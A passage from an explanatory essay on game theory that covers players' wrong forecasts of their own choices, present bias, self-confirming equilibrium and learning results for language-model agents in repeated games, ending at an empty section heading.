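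In these models, Ann's beliefs are those she holds while still deciding. She has beliefs about what would follow each available move, but not about which move she will make. Bonanno takes this from philosophers such as Isaac Levi, who held that people cannot predict a choice while deliberating about it. Ann's choice is irrational if she believes that some alternative would certainly give her a higher payoff.

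He then assumes that players choose rationally whenever they move, believe that those who move later will choose rationally, believe that later players will believe the same of those after them, and so on. In games where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and have no relevant ties in their payoffs, this leads to the backward-induction path. For more general games, his procedure works back from the last moves, deleting choices that are certain to be worse than some alternative. The endings that remain are exactly those the assumptions allow.

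This result differs from the one in the path-only model of the two firms, where Ann could go down because her belief in Bob's rationality did not cover his reply to a move she was certain not to make. In Bonanno's model, she cannot predict her own current choice, so she treats "up" as possible until she has chosen. Her belief that Bob will choose rationally therefore covers his reply to "up" as well. She expects him to go left, so she goes up, the backward-induction move, for a payoff of 3.

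In the three-move centipede, Bob stops because he must believe at his turn that Ann will choose rationally at the third move, whatever she has just done. This assumption about a later player has much the same effect as belief in continuation consistency.

Own-action independence is still necessary when players move simultaneously. Without it, a suspect in the Prisoner's Dilemma could rationally stay quiet because she believes the other suspect will do whatever she does. Bonanno therefore adds the condition that a player who thinks some combination of the others' simultaneous moves is possible alongside one of her options must think it possible alongside every other option she has.

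Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, uses similar models to characterise Nash equilibrium paths. Play follows such a path if, at every point it reaches, the player who moves is rational, has no false beliefs and is certain what would follow each of her options. Her beliefs about what would follow an option she rejects cannot be false in such a model, because the model does not specify what would have happened. Bonanno states the result for games in which nobody moves twice on the same path, and explains how to extend it.

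Leaving out reactions to surprises makes it harder to represent strong rationalizability. Adding the assumption that players believe earlier moves were rational narrows the prediction to a single path in one of Bonanno's examples. But strong rationalizability also restricts how players would change their beliefs at points that play may not reach, and his models do not represent those changes. In 2014 he considered it an open question how to express strong rationalizability fully in such models.

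### Moves a player has never thought of

A player with partial introspection still knows the rules of the game, so she could think about any of her turns if she chose to. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper study players who cannot do this because they are unaware of some of the moves. They see a simpler game than the real one until something reveals the rest. A player's full strategy describes what she would do if she came to see the game in a certain way. She cannot have it as a plan at the start, because it includes choices at information sets that she cannot yet conceive of. Heifetz and his co-authors can still apply versions of rationalizability, because these require only that players respond well to the game as they see it at each point.

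Unawareness can lower a player's payoff much more than not knowing her own reactions does. Suppose that in the three-move centipede Ann has an extra option at the third move, worth 5 to her and 3 to Bob. Bob knows about it, but Ann would discover it only on reaching that move. If she continued at the first move, Bob would continue too, since 3 is more than the 2 he gets by stopping. But Ann initially sees only the ordinary centipede and expects Bob to stop, so she stops at once and gets 1 instead of 5. She would have chosen well at the third move without planning for it, but her incomplete picture of the game led her to misjudge what Bob would do.

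### What ignorance costs

When players know the rules, the same strategies are rationalizable in the games the equivalence results cover, whether or not players can foresee how they would react to a surprise. However, other players may have to know more about Ann than she does. In the north–south game, she may be certain that Bob will quit and have no plan beyond going south. Bob continues because he foresees that she will take this as a sign that he means to choose right, and will go on. If x is the probability he gives to her going on, continuing is worth 8x + 4(1 − x) to him, which is more than the 6.1 he gets by quitting if x is above 0.525. If he thinks the probability that she would panic and stop is above 0.475, he quits, and both lose the chance of 8.

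Not knowing how she would react can also matter when Ann is otherwise indifferent. Suppose she gets 6 in either direction if Bob quits. If she is certain that he will quit, she may as well go north. If he then continues, she expects "right", stops and gets 2, when she could have had 8 by going south. Thinking about this surprise beforehand would have given her a reason to go south without lowering her expected payoff. Strong rationalizability allows this mistake even for a player with full introspection, which is why the equivalence still holds. Prudent rationalizability rules it out, because "south, then stop" is never worse than "north, then stop" and is better if Bob continues. But a prudent player gives each of Bob's moves some positive probability, so she must work out all her reactions in advance.

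## Plans built on a wrong forecast of one's own choices

A wrong forecast of her own choices can lead a player into a bad move or keep her from a good one, because she relies on it when she plans. She usually loses little if she instead has no idea how she would react to a surprise, since she then doesn't count on any particular reaction.

### Three errors in the concert game

In the concert game, Ann gets 2 if she stays out. If she enters, she gets 3 if both players choose C, 1 if both choose M, and 0 if they choose differently. Let p be the probability she initially assigns to Bob choosing C. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The last column shows her expected loss from forecasting her own choice wrongly, calculated from her initial beliefs.

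| Error | p | Ann expects to choose | Ann would in fact choose | First move | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heart | 0.9 | C | M | Enter | 1.9 |
| Needless caution | 0.9 | M | C | Stay out | 0.7 |
| Harmless error | 0.5 | M | C | Stay out | 0 |

In the change of heart, Ann enters because she expects 2.7 from C. Once inside, she comes to believe that Bob will choose C with probability only 0.1. M is now worth 0.9 to her and C only 0.3, so she chooses M. Each move was a best reply to her beliefs at the time, but every version of rationalizability excludes the combination "enter, then M". Had she foreseen the change, she would have stayed out for 2, because by her initial beliefs entering and then choosing M is worth 0.1.

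The chain rule excludes this change, because Ann was certain that she would enter and so learns nothing by entering. A change of mind based on evidence is different. Suppose she expects to overhear a remark after entering that will either make her certain of C (with probability 8/9) or lower her estimate to 0.1 (with probability 1/9). Her initial estimate is still 0.9, but entering is now worth about 2.77, because she can adapt her choice to what she hears. The harm in the table comes from a change that she neither expects nor has any reason for. A change of taste could do the same harm without breaking the chain rule. For instance, she might keep her estimate of 0.9 but develop a craving for Mozart worth more than 2.6 to her, with or without Bob.

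Ann's entry also misleads Bob. If he reasons as strong rationalizability assumes, he takes her entry as a sign that she will choose C, so he chooses C himself. Both then get nothing, although he would have got 3 from M.

Bob's inference is safe only if few of the people who enter change their minds, because M becomes his better choice once more than a quarter of them end up choosing M. Even a small number of waverers can make M better for him. Suppose every steady Ann stays out because she expects Bob to answer entry with M. Then only waverers enter, so Bob is right to choose M and the steady Anns are right to stay out. Strong rationalizability excludes this pattern when Bob can be sure that Ann will do what she planned.

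In the case of needless caution, Ann thinks Bob would very likely choose C but expects that she would choose M, perhaps because she thinks she would panic. Entering then seems worth 0.1 to her, so she stays out. In fact she would have chosen C, for an expected payoff of 2.7. Neither of them finds this out, and Bob sees only that she took a safe option.

If p is 0.5, the same wrong forecast does no harm. Entering is worth 0.5 if she chooses M and 1.5 if she chooses C, and both are less than 2.

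### When a wrong forecast matters

Write v(a, s) for Ann's expected payoff, given her present beliefs about Bob, if she makes move a now and later behaves as s describes. Suppose s is what she would really do, but she forecasts something else and therefore picks the move â. Her error costs her

max v(a, s) − v(â, s),

where the maximum runs over all the moves she could make now. The cost is zero if â is also a best move given her true behaviour, so the forecast matters only if correcting it would change what she ought to do now. In the concert game, entering is never worthwhile if she goes on to choose M, so the two forecasts recommend different first moves exactly when p is above two thirds, where entering to choose C beats staying out.

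An error about one later choice can't change the value of a current move by more than the probability of reaching that choice times the difference in payoff there. If the best move is better than the alternatives by more than this amount, the error doesn't change which move the player should choose. In Rosenthal's long centipede, self-doubt lowered the value of continuing by only about 0.02, and stopping was already the better choice.

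Ann discovers her error if the move she picks can take her to the point she was wrong about, as it does in the change of heart. Needless caution keeps her away from that point, so she does not discover the error.

### Preferences that change over time

Changes of taste are a more familiar source of wrong self-forecasts than unexplained changes of belief. The economist Robert Strotz was among the first to model changes of taste, in 1955. He remarks, in a line that opens Ali's *Learning Self-Control* (2011), that someone who keeps going back on his plans may learn to distrust himself and do something about it. Strotz's advice, known as consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually carry out.

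Much later work uses a simple formula for a bias towards the present, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). If u is the benefit a person gets in each period, then at time t she maximises

U = u(t) + β[δu(t+1) + δ²u(t+2) + …].

The factor δ discounts each further period at a steady rate, while β, which is below one, discounts everything that isn't immediate. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used these preferences to compare sophisticated people, who know that their β will be just as low next week, with naive people, who think it will be one from next week on.

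Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 1, and Ann must do a chore in one of three weeks. The chore takes 4 units of effort in the first week, 6 in the second and 10 in the third. In the second week she would put it off, because 6 now feels worse than half of 10. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this in the first week, compares 4 with half of 10, and does the chore at once. If she is naive, she expects to do it in the second week, compares 4 with half of 6, and waits. In the second week she waits again, so she does the chore in the third week, when it takes 10 units of effort.

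A partly naive person expects her β to be somewhere between its true value and 1. In this example, Ann predicts that she would do the chore in the second week if she expects a β above 0.6. An expected β of 0.55 is wrong but harmless, because she still foresees the delay. If she expects 0.65, she puts the chore off, and the error harms her as much as complete naivety would.

Naivety can also help. Suppose Ann can have a treat only once, and its pleasure is 4 in the first week, 6 in the second or 10 in the third. In the second week she would take it, since 6 now beats half of 10. A sophisticated Ann foresees this and takes 4 in the first week, because half of 6 is only 3. A naive Ann plans to wait for the 10 but takes the 6 in the second week. She ends up with more pleasure, though her first-week preferences value this outcome at 3 rather than 4. The calculation of losses above uses her preferences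 at the moment of choice, so this counts as a loss. Someone who thinks β is merely a weakness would count it as a gain.

Ann's forecast can even be wrong about a choice she is certain to face and still not change what she does. Suppose she spreads savings of 1 over three periods, with β still 0.5 and δ still 1, and her benefit in each period is the logarithm of what she spends. She spends half in the first period whether she is naive or sophisticated. If she is naive, she plans to spend a quarter in each of the other two periods, but actually spends a third and then a sixth. Her forecast of how she will divide the remainder doesn't affect her first choice because, with logarithms, it only adds a term to her calculation that is the same however much she leaves.

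### Naive players facing each other

When two people bargain, one person's wrong forecast of their own choices can prevent an agreement. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a sum of 1. Ann makes an offer this week. If Bob refuses, he makes an offer next week. If Ann refuses that, she makes a final offer in the third week, when she can claim everything. Both have β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, so they value money a week away at 0.4 of its amount.

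If Ann is naive, she thinks she will be patient next week and refuse anything below 0.8. That would leave Bob 0.2, worth 0.08 to him today, so she offers him 0.08. Bob knows she will settle for 0.4, which would leave him 0.6, worth 0.24 today. He refuses, and a week later she accepts 0.4. If she had predicted her own choice correctly, she could have offered 0.24 at once and kept 0.76.

Ann reaches this outcome only because she makes a second error, assuming that Bob shares her opinion of her future patience. If she knew that he expected her to settle for 0.4, she would offer him 0.24 even if she thought he was wrong.

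If the offers alternate forever and Bob is also naive about himself, they never agree. With the same numbers, the proposer always offers about 0.12, and the other holds out for about 0.35. This assumes that they learn nothing from refusals. After a few weeks, most people would suspect they had misjudged something, although they might blame the other person's stubbornness before they questioned their forecast of their own behaviour.

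Such disagreements don't fit easily into standard game theory, which often assumes that players start from the same beliefs and differ only because they have different information. The working paper *Behavioral Players in a Game* finds that when naive or sophisticated players face fully rational ones, the players must hold different beliefs that private information cannot explain, and that the usual definitions of equilibrium need changing. Gans and Landry (2016), in *Procrastination in Teams*, show that naivety and present bias can make someone a better teammate by allowing the team to perform at its best without free-riding. This result holds only in a model that is more flexible than earlier ones about how naive players reassess their situation.

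### Learning about one's own temptations

Ali asks when experience corrects these errors. He divides a person into a far-sighted Planner, who decides how much freedom to allow, and a short-sighted Doer, who acts on impulse. The Planner doesn't know how strong the Doer's temptation is, and learns about it only by watching what the Doer does when free to choose.

In his simplest model, an activity such as exercise brings a benefit b and has a cost that varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The Planner wants to exercise whenever the cost is below b. The Doer exercises only when the cost is below θb, where θ measures self-control. The Planner can commit to exercising every day or leave the choice to the Doer.

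Let b be 0.75, and suppose θ is either 1 (no temptation) or 0.5. Commitment is worth 0.25 a day, which is b minus the average cost. Freedom is worth about 0.28 a day if θ is 1, because the Doer then skips only the days when the cost exceeds b, and about 0.21 if θ is 0.5. The Planner should therefore allow freedom if θ is 1 and commit if it is 0.5.

If the Doer is weak-willed, Ali proves that an over-optimistic Planner who starts by allowing freedom will, with probability one, see enough skipped days to commit eventually. If the Doer is strong-willed, the Planner may still commit after a run of bad luck, after which there is nothing more to observe. Suppose the Planner starts out 60 per cent confident that the Doer is strong-willed, sees only whether the Doer exercises, and gives almost no weight to the future. A strong-willed Doer skips a quarter of all days and a weak-willed one five eighths,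 so a single skipped day lowers this confidence to 37.5 per cent. That is below the 56 per cent needed to justify freedom, so the Planner commits for good. A more patient Planner would experiment for longer but could still end up committing for good.

In this model, excessive trust in oneself disappears, but excessive distrust can last. Similarly, Ann tests her forecast in the concert game only if she enters, so she can discover a change of heart but not needless caution. Ali connects lasting distrust with the psychological view that compulsions and rigid habits can come from a false belief that one would otherwise lose control.

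Partial commitment can solve the problem. Suppose the Planner pays a deposit and gets a refund x whenever the Doer exercises. The Doer then exercises if the cost is below θb + x. With a refund of 0.375, a weak-willed Doer in the example exercises on exactly the days the Planner wants, and a deposit of about 0.28 makes the arrangement break even on average. A strong-willed Doer would never skip a day under the same contract, so a single skipped day reveals weak will. If the Doer goes long enough without skipping, the Planner can be practically certain that the Doer is strong-willed. In Ali's model the Planner always prefers such a contract to full commitment, keeps learning, and eventually discovers whether the Doer's will is weak or strong.

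His general condition, full commitment distinguishability, applies to any two Doers of whom a fully informed Planner would bind the first completely but not the second. It requires that some commitment bind the first completely but leave the second some choice. The condition guarantees that the Planner, however impatient, ends up doing as well as if the Doer's type had been known from the start. In some settings, it is also necessary for this result.

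Saving meets the condition, since people can lock away a minimum amount and still decide whether to save more. But having more options doesn't always help. In one of Ali's examples, adding a weaker incentive makes some freedom worthwhile for people with the most self-control, while people with slightly less still do best if fully bound. Any incentive strong enough to bind the second group also binds the first, so the Planner can no longer tell them apart.

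Ali's results describe the long run. He allows that people may start out optimistic and learn slowly, especially if they are also unsure how much they gain from the activity. His Planner learns automatically from every free choice, but someone who has to think about past failures to learn from them could put off that thinking too.

### When the intention affects the payoff

In the examples so far, Ann's forecast affects her payoff only through the moves she makes because of it. In *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2020) study games in which payoffs can also depend directly on what players intend. Each type of player has an intended action and an actual one. One of their interpretations is self-control, as when somebody intends to exercise but doesn't. In equilibrium, intended and actual actions must match, and no player prefers a different action given what everyone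 intends.

Sometimes several intentions pass this test. Their example, adapted from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, is a shopper who compares what she gets with what she expected to get. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 1 to her and costs 1.2. She feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. If she intends to buy, buying gives her −0.2 and leaving gives her −0.8, because the disappointment of going without the shoes (−2) outweighs the pleasure of keeping her money (1.2). So she buys. If she doesn't intend to buy, leaving gives her 0 and buying gives her −1.6, so she leaves. With the other numbers unchanged, she would follow through on either intention at any price between two thirds and 1.5.

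In other games, a player has no intention that she would want to carry out. Suppose Ann wants to surprise Bob by doing something he thought impossible, and he always knows what she intends. If she intends to go left, she would rather go right, and vice versa. An equilibrium exists if Ann has two types, one intending left and the other right, and each is certain that Bob takes her for the other. Each type can then carry out her intention and still expect to surprise him, but only because he is wrong about her.

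In ordinary games with finitely many types and actions, an equilibrium always exists if players may choose at random. Bjorndahl and colleagues show that there may be none when a player's preferences depend on what others believe. Suppose Ann prefers right if Bob is certain that she will go left, and otherwise prefers left. If she plans to go left and Bob is certain of it, she wants to go right. But if Bob knows that she plans to go right with any positive probability, he can't be certain that she will go left, so she wants to go left for certain.

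The model can describe someone who intends to exercise and then stays at home, but equilibrium excludes her because it requires people to do what they intend.

### Treating one person as several players

Theorists often treat a person whose preferences change as several players, one for each moment of choice. In the concert game, an early Ann would decide whether to enter and a late Ann would choose the concert. Early Ann enters because she expects late Ann and Bob to choose C, and late Ann chooses M because she expects Bob to choose M. Early Ann is wrong about another player, but each Ann responds well to her own beliefs, so the change of heart is no longer a failure of rationality.

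The drawback of splitting Ann in two is that the theory predicts much less. Even strong rationalizability removes nothing. If early Ann enters, Bob can infer that she expected late Ann to choose C, but he has no reason to think she was right. The split doesn't reduce the loss from a wrong forecast either, since an early Ann who stays out needlessly still gives up an expected 0.7.

Battigalli and De Vito object that the usual approach treats a person's knowledge of her later selves like her knowledge of other people. Theorists then assume that everyone predicts everyone correctly, which may be reasonable when a person predicts her own behaviour but is much less so when she predicts someone else's. Battigalli and De Vito suggest keeping Ann as one player who correctly foresees how her preferences will change and plans around it. Her plan may not be the one she would most like to follow. In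 the chore example, a sophisticated Ann would like to commit to doing the chore in the second week, and she does it in the first only because she knows she would not keep to that plan. Rationality in their framework still requires her to do what she planned, so a naive Ann who keeps putting off the chore isn't rational.

A theorist has to decide what each player expects later players to do, even when a different person makes each move. In *Doing It Now, Later, or Never*, Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues (2016) study centipede games played by an infinite sequence of players, and they still need separate definitions of equilibrium for naive and sophisticated players.

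## False beliefs that play never corrects

In the concert game, if Ann stays out from needless caution, she never finds out that she would have chosen well. Her beliefs about other people can be just as hard to correct, even if she plays the same game every day and remembers everything. She learns how Bob replies to the moves she makes, but not how he would reply to the moves she avoids, and she may avoid those moves only because she is wrong about his replies.

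### Self-confirming equilibrium

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave the general definition of self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. It is a stable pattern of play in which each player's moves are a best reply to her beliefs, and those beliefs are right about whatever she observes but may be wrong about everything else. According to *Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2015), Hahn had already described firms that misjudge demand at prices they do not charge in 1977, and Battigalli had defined a version for games in 1987.

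The two-firm game has an equilibrium of this kind. Ann plays "down" every day and gets 1 because she believes "up" would give her nothing. Because she never plays "up", she never learns that Bob would respond with "left", which would give her 3.

This is also a Nash equilibrium path, as it always is when there are two players and both know the whole path. If we replace each player's moves off the path with the ones the other player expects, we get a Nash equilibrium with the same path. With three players, two of them may expect different moves from the third off the path, and then no single replacement can match both expectations.

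*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game of this type that Fudenberg and David Kreps devised. Ann goes across or down. If she goes across, Bob goes across or down. If either of them goes down, Cora chooses left or right without knowing which of them did. The payoffs to Ann and Bob below are illustrative.

| Ending | Ann | Bob | Cora |
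|---|---|---|---|
| Both go across | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann goes down, Cora chooses left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann goes down, Cora chooses right | 0 | 3 | x |
| Bob goes down, Cora chooses left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob goes down, Cora chooses right | 0 | 3 | y |

Let p be the probability that Cora would choose left. Going down gives Ann an expected payoff of 3p, so she goes across only if p is at most one third. It gives Bob 3(1 − p), so he goes across only if p is at least two thirds. In a Nash equilibrium both respond to the same p, so they cannot both go across. In a self-confirming equilibrium they can, if Ann is certain that Cora would choose right and Bob is certain that she would choose left. Each gets 1 every time they play, and Cora never moves, so play never tests their beliefs. Yet whatever Cora would do, at least one of them would have an expected payoff of 1.5 or more from going down.

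Even in a two-player game, play can depart from Nash equilibrium if people see only their own games. Suppose many Anns and Bobs meet at random to play the concert game. Half the Anns enter and choose C, the Bobs they meet choose C, and these Anns get 3. The other Anns stay out for 2 because they think Bobs choose M. In a Nash equilibrium, some Anns could enter while others stay out only if entering and staying out were equally good. That would require Bobs to choose C exactly two thirds of the time, but here they always choose it. If the Anns told each other what happened in their games, those who stay out would discover their mistake. Dekel and colleagues assume that everybody knows the whole path, which excludes this case but not the disagreement about Cora.

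### What patient players find out

The Ann who runs a firm could test her belief by going up once. Suppose she thinks the probability that Bob would answer "left" is 0.1, and that one trial would settle the question for good. Going up is worth 0.3 today and going down is worth 1, so the trial costs her 0.7. If it succeeds, she gains 2 on every later day. Let δ be the value she puts on a payoff tomorrow relative to the same payoff today. The trial is worthwhile if

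0.1 × 2 × δ / (1 − δ) > 0.7,

that is, if δ is above 7/9, or about 0.78. If she gave "left" a probability of only 0.01, δ would have to be above 0.98. So enough patience can overcome any degree of pessimism short of certainty.

In their summary of research on such learning, Fudenberg and Kamada report that very patient players experiment enough to rule out outcomes that are not Nash equilibria, but not necessarily enough to justify backward induction. The following game shows how errors that backward induction would rule out can survive.

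| Move | Player | Payoffs after "stop" (Ann, Bob) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | 1, 0 | Bob moves |
| Second | Bob | 0, 1 | Cora moves |
| Third | Cora | – | left gives 2, 3; right gives 0, 0 |

Cora gets 1 from left and 0 from right, so she would choose left. By backward induction, Bob and Ann should continue. But suppose Bob believes she would choose left with a probability of only 0.1. He then expects 0.3 from continuing, so he stops whenever he gets a turn. Ann experiments by continuing, gets 0, and correctly concludes that she should stop at once.

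Bob, like Ann, would give up 0.7 by experimenting and could gain 2 at each later turn. But he gets a turn only when Ann experiments. If that happens on one day in a hundred, the benefit shrinks by a factor of 100, and δ has to be above 0.997 for his experiment to be worthwhile. Ann also has less reason to experiment as she learns more about Bob, so his turns become rarer. Her belief about him is accurate only because he is wrong about Cora. Their strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, since stopping doesn't lower Bob's payoff when his turn never comes.

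### Reasoning from other people's payoffs

Bob could avoid this mistake without experimenting if he knew Cora's payoffs. Dekel and colleagues add this kind of reasoning about other players' payoffs to self-confirming equilibrium. In a *rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium*, everybody knows the path and the payoffs, and each player expects the others to use strategies that make sense given these facts. A strategy makes sense if some belief that fits the path makes it a best reply at every information set that the strategy itself does not rule out. That belief must also attribute strategies that make sense to the other players.

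Cora's strategy cannot stop her turn from being reached, so it must prescribe "left". Bob therefore continues, and so does Ann. In the two-firm game, Bob's strategy must prescribe "left" after "up" for the same reason, so Ann goes up.

In the game where Ann and Bob disagree about Cora, the result depends on x, Cora's payoff from choosing right after Ann has gone down, and y, her payoff from choosing right after Bob has gone down. If both are positive, Cora would choose right whomever she suspected, so Bob goes down; if both are negative, she would choose left, so Ann goes down. But if x is positive and y is negative, Cora's best choice depends on whom she suspects. Ann can then go across because she expects Cora to suspect her and choose right, while Bob goes across because he expects Cora to suspect him and choose left. Both forecasts are reasonable, but at least one is wrong, so knowing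 the payoffs does not always bring play back to a Nash equilibrium.

It also does not exclude every mistake about a player who has already surprised the others. Suppose that Ann, instead of Cora, makes the third move in the last table, with the same payoffs to Ann and Bob. Left gives her 2 and right gives her 0. The strategy "stop, then right" now passes the test, because by stopping she rules out her own later turn. Bob may therefore expect her to go right if she continues. He would then stop, so Ann stops at once. Even if Ann knows that she would go left, this doesn't help her, because she reaches that move only if Bob continues.

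Dekel and colleagues allow this because Bob might take an unexpected move as a sign that Ann's payoffs are not what he thought. Suppose one Ann in a thousand has unusual tastes, always continues at her first turn and would choose right at the third move. If all the ordinary Anns stop at their first turn, everyone who continues is unusual, and Bob is right to stop. A theory that required Ann to choose left at the third move would exclude this outcome if there were no unusual Anns, but would have to allow it if there were one in a million. Dekel and colleagues want a prediction that does not depend on such small doubts. The drawback is that Bob cannot rely on Ann's payoffs to predict her third move after she unexpectedly continues, as he would under backwards rationalizability.

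They also suggest a test. People who know nothing about their opponents' payoffs should be able to settle into any self-confirming equilibrium, while people who know those payoffs should settle only into the rationalizable ones. Telling people the money payoffs doesn't quite give them this knowledge, because they may suspect each other of altruism or spite.

### Learning about play that one does not see

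Fudenberg and Kamada extend this reasoning to players who observe different things. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder might see only the winning price. Their *rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium* requires a player's beliefs to fit what she sees and what she knows about others' observations.

In the main example, Ann decides whether to join a game in which Bob and Cora each choose heads or tails. Bob wins 1 from Cora if their choices match and loses 1 to her if they don't. If Ann joins, she gets Bob's result plus 0.1, and otherwise she gets 0. If Bob wins with probability w, Ann's expected payoff from joining is 2w − 0.9, so she should join when w is above 0.45.

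If Bob and Cora play only when Ann joins, Ann may stay out forever because she thinks Cora would outguess Bob. She can believe this because they have had no practice and any choice of heads or tails is rationalizable. Now suppose Bob and Cora play every day whether or not Ann joins, and see each other's choices, while Ann sees nothing unless she joins. She can then reason that they have had time to learn, so neither can still be outguessing the other and each must be winning half the time. Joining is therefore worth 0.1, and she joins. This reasoning rules out a mistake about behaviour Ann has never seen, provided she knows what Bob and Cora observe and believes their play has settled down.

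Fudenberg and Kamada also assume that if Bob was certain of what Cora would do later, he remains certain of it after an unexpected move by Ann. They concede that other assumptions could be reasonable, since whatever made Ann act strangely might affect Cora too. Their main analysis covers only games in which nobody moves twice on the same path, so players never have to forecast their own later choices.

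Players who are unaware of some moves face a further difficulty, because a discovery changes the game they believe they are playing. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, Burkhard Schipper (2021) models such players over repeated rounds, with each player choosing a strongly rationalizable strategy in every round. He shows that some such process always leads to a game in which nobody discovers anything more, and which has a self-confirming equilibrium in strongly rationalizable strategies. Players may still be unaware of some moves when discovery ends. In the centipede game where Ann does not know about her option worth 5 at the third move, she stops at once, so she discovers nothing new and can go on taking 1 forever.

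### Agents that learn to predict each other

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, applies the theory of learning in games to agents built on language models. The agents play the same simultaneous game infinitely many times and see all past actions. Kang calls an agent reasonably reasoning if it updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by Bayes' rule and if, along the history that actually occurs, its plan for the rest of the game eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best plan given those beliefs. Such an agent may play badly for a long time at first, and its plans for histories that never occur may be poor.

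The main theorem needs two more assumptions. The first, called a "grain of truth", is that the agent's initial beliefs give positive probability to anything that can happen in actual play. An agent satisfies this if it initially gives the others' true strategies some positive weight. The second assumption excludes certain games of conflict, such as rock–paper–scissors, in which every player would do badly by openly committing to one action.

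Kang proves that play approaches Nash equilibrium under these assumptions. For any margin of error, after some time the remaining play is within that margin of what some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce.

The theorem allows agents to be wrong about each other off the path of play. Suppose Ann and Bob play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player loses 5. Ann always cooperates because she believes that Bob would punish a single defection forever. In fact he would cooperate whatever she did, so she could get 5 a round by defecting. Because she never defects, she never sees evidence against her belief. The theorem still holds, because the same path of play occurs in a Nash equilibrium in which Bob does punish defection. It therefore describes what an observer would see if the agents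 were left alone, but gives very little information about what would happen if one of them did something new.

Language models do not calculate exact best replies, so Kang proposes a different decision rule. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponents at random, according to its beliefs, and chooses the best plan as if that hypothesis were certain. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂, … and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) compared with an exact best reply. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 the bound is 0.18, and with 0.99 and 0.01 it is about 0.02.

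To show that this loss disappears, Kang assumes that the agent considers a finite list of strategies that includes the true one. Kang also assumes that experience eventually removes every strategy that would make the agent misjudge the value of any of its own plans, including plans that depart from the usual path. If Ann's list includes both a Bob who punishes and a Bob who never does, she cannot learn which is right just by cooperating. Random drawing may help, since she would eventually draw the Bob who never punishes, defect, and find out, but this could end the cooperation. Kang verifies the second assumption only for short lists that leave out close duplicates of the intended strategy. The general theorem therefore allows false beliefs about unreached play, while the result for this decision rule assumes that the ones relevant to planning will eventually disappear.

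The result also requires the agent to carry out the plan it has selected, which is again the condition of consistency between plan and behaviour. An agent that draws a new hypothesis every round may violate this condition by dropping a plan after one move.

### Agents that predict themselves

Kang's agents form beliefs only about others. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent considers many possible "universes", each describing both its own behaviour and its surroundings, and updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as after what it observes. The model deliberately drops own-action independence, so an agent's action can be evidence about other agents, for example if they might be copies of it.

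In a single-round game, the agent values an action by its expected payoff given that it takes that action, as players do in the path-only model. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's behaviour is best by this measure, and its predictions exactly match what happens.

If an agent is certain that it will cooperate, Bayes' rule does not determine what it should expect if it defects. To solve this, Meulemans and colleagues take a sequence of predictions that give every action nonzero probability, let the probability of the unused actions shrink to zero, and keep the conditional predictions that result. De Vito's solution is similar but uses infinitesimals.

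Their example is a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each agent assigns probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. Conditional on defecting itself, each agent expects the other to defect with probability ε / ε = 1, however small ε is. Each therefore expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so both cooperate, and the outcome agrees with their predictions.

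Cooperation here depends on a belief about an action that neither agent takes. Suppose the agent had instead given probability ε to defecting alone. In the limit it would still be certain that both cooperate, but it would expect 3 from defecting. If it thinks the other would defect along with it with probability r, it expects 3 − 2r from defecting, so it cooperates only if r is at least one half. Two agents that have nothing in common could both believe r is 1, cooperate, and never find out they were wrong. Meulemans and colleagues also define an "embedded equilibrium", in which all agents evaluate unused actions with the same given distribution over how the agents might be related. This removes disagreements, but someone has to supply the distribution.

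If the agent predicts the same behaviour from others whatever it does, a subjective embedded equilibrium reduces to an ordinary subjective equilibrium, in which only beliefs about external events matter. In the one-shot game, r is then 0 and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that in repeated games where everyone sees all actions, every ordinary subjective equilibrium has the same path of play as some Nash equilibrium. Disagreements like the one about Cora do not prevent this, because everyone can see who departed from the path. The result fails in more general settings, where an agent may be convinced that any change in its behaviour would bring disaster and so never collect the evidence that would prove it wrong.

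Agents can also come to cooperate by learning. Suppose two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise takes it to be an independent draw from the same set of possible strategies. Let m be the probability that a strategy drawn from this set would have defected in every round so far if its opponent did too. After a run of mutual defection, each agent's probability that the other is a copy is α / (α + (1 − α)m), and the agents cooperate once this exceeds one half. If α is 0.2, this happens when m falls below 0.25. If m never falls far enough, they defect forever. Both outcomes are approximate subjective embedded equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the agents' initial beliefs.

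The agents described so far choose the best plan without using their predictions of their own later actions. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that looks one step ahead and assumes that it will then act as it predicts. Overly cautious predictions of its own behaviour can therefore keep it from ever trying an action. With a grain of truth, these predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only along the history that actually occurs. Their proof that such an agent ends up planning optimally needs additional assumptions.

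### How well language models fit

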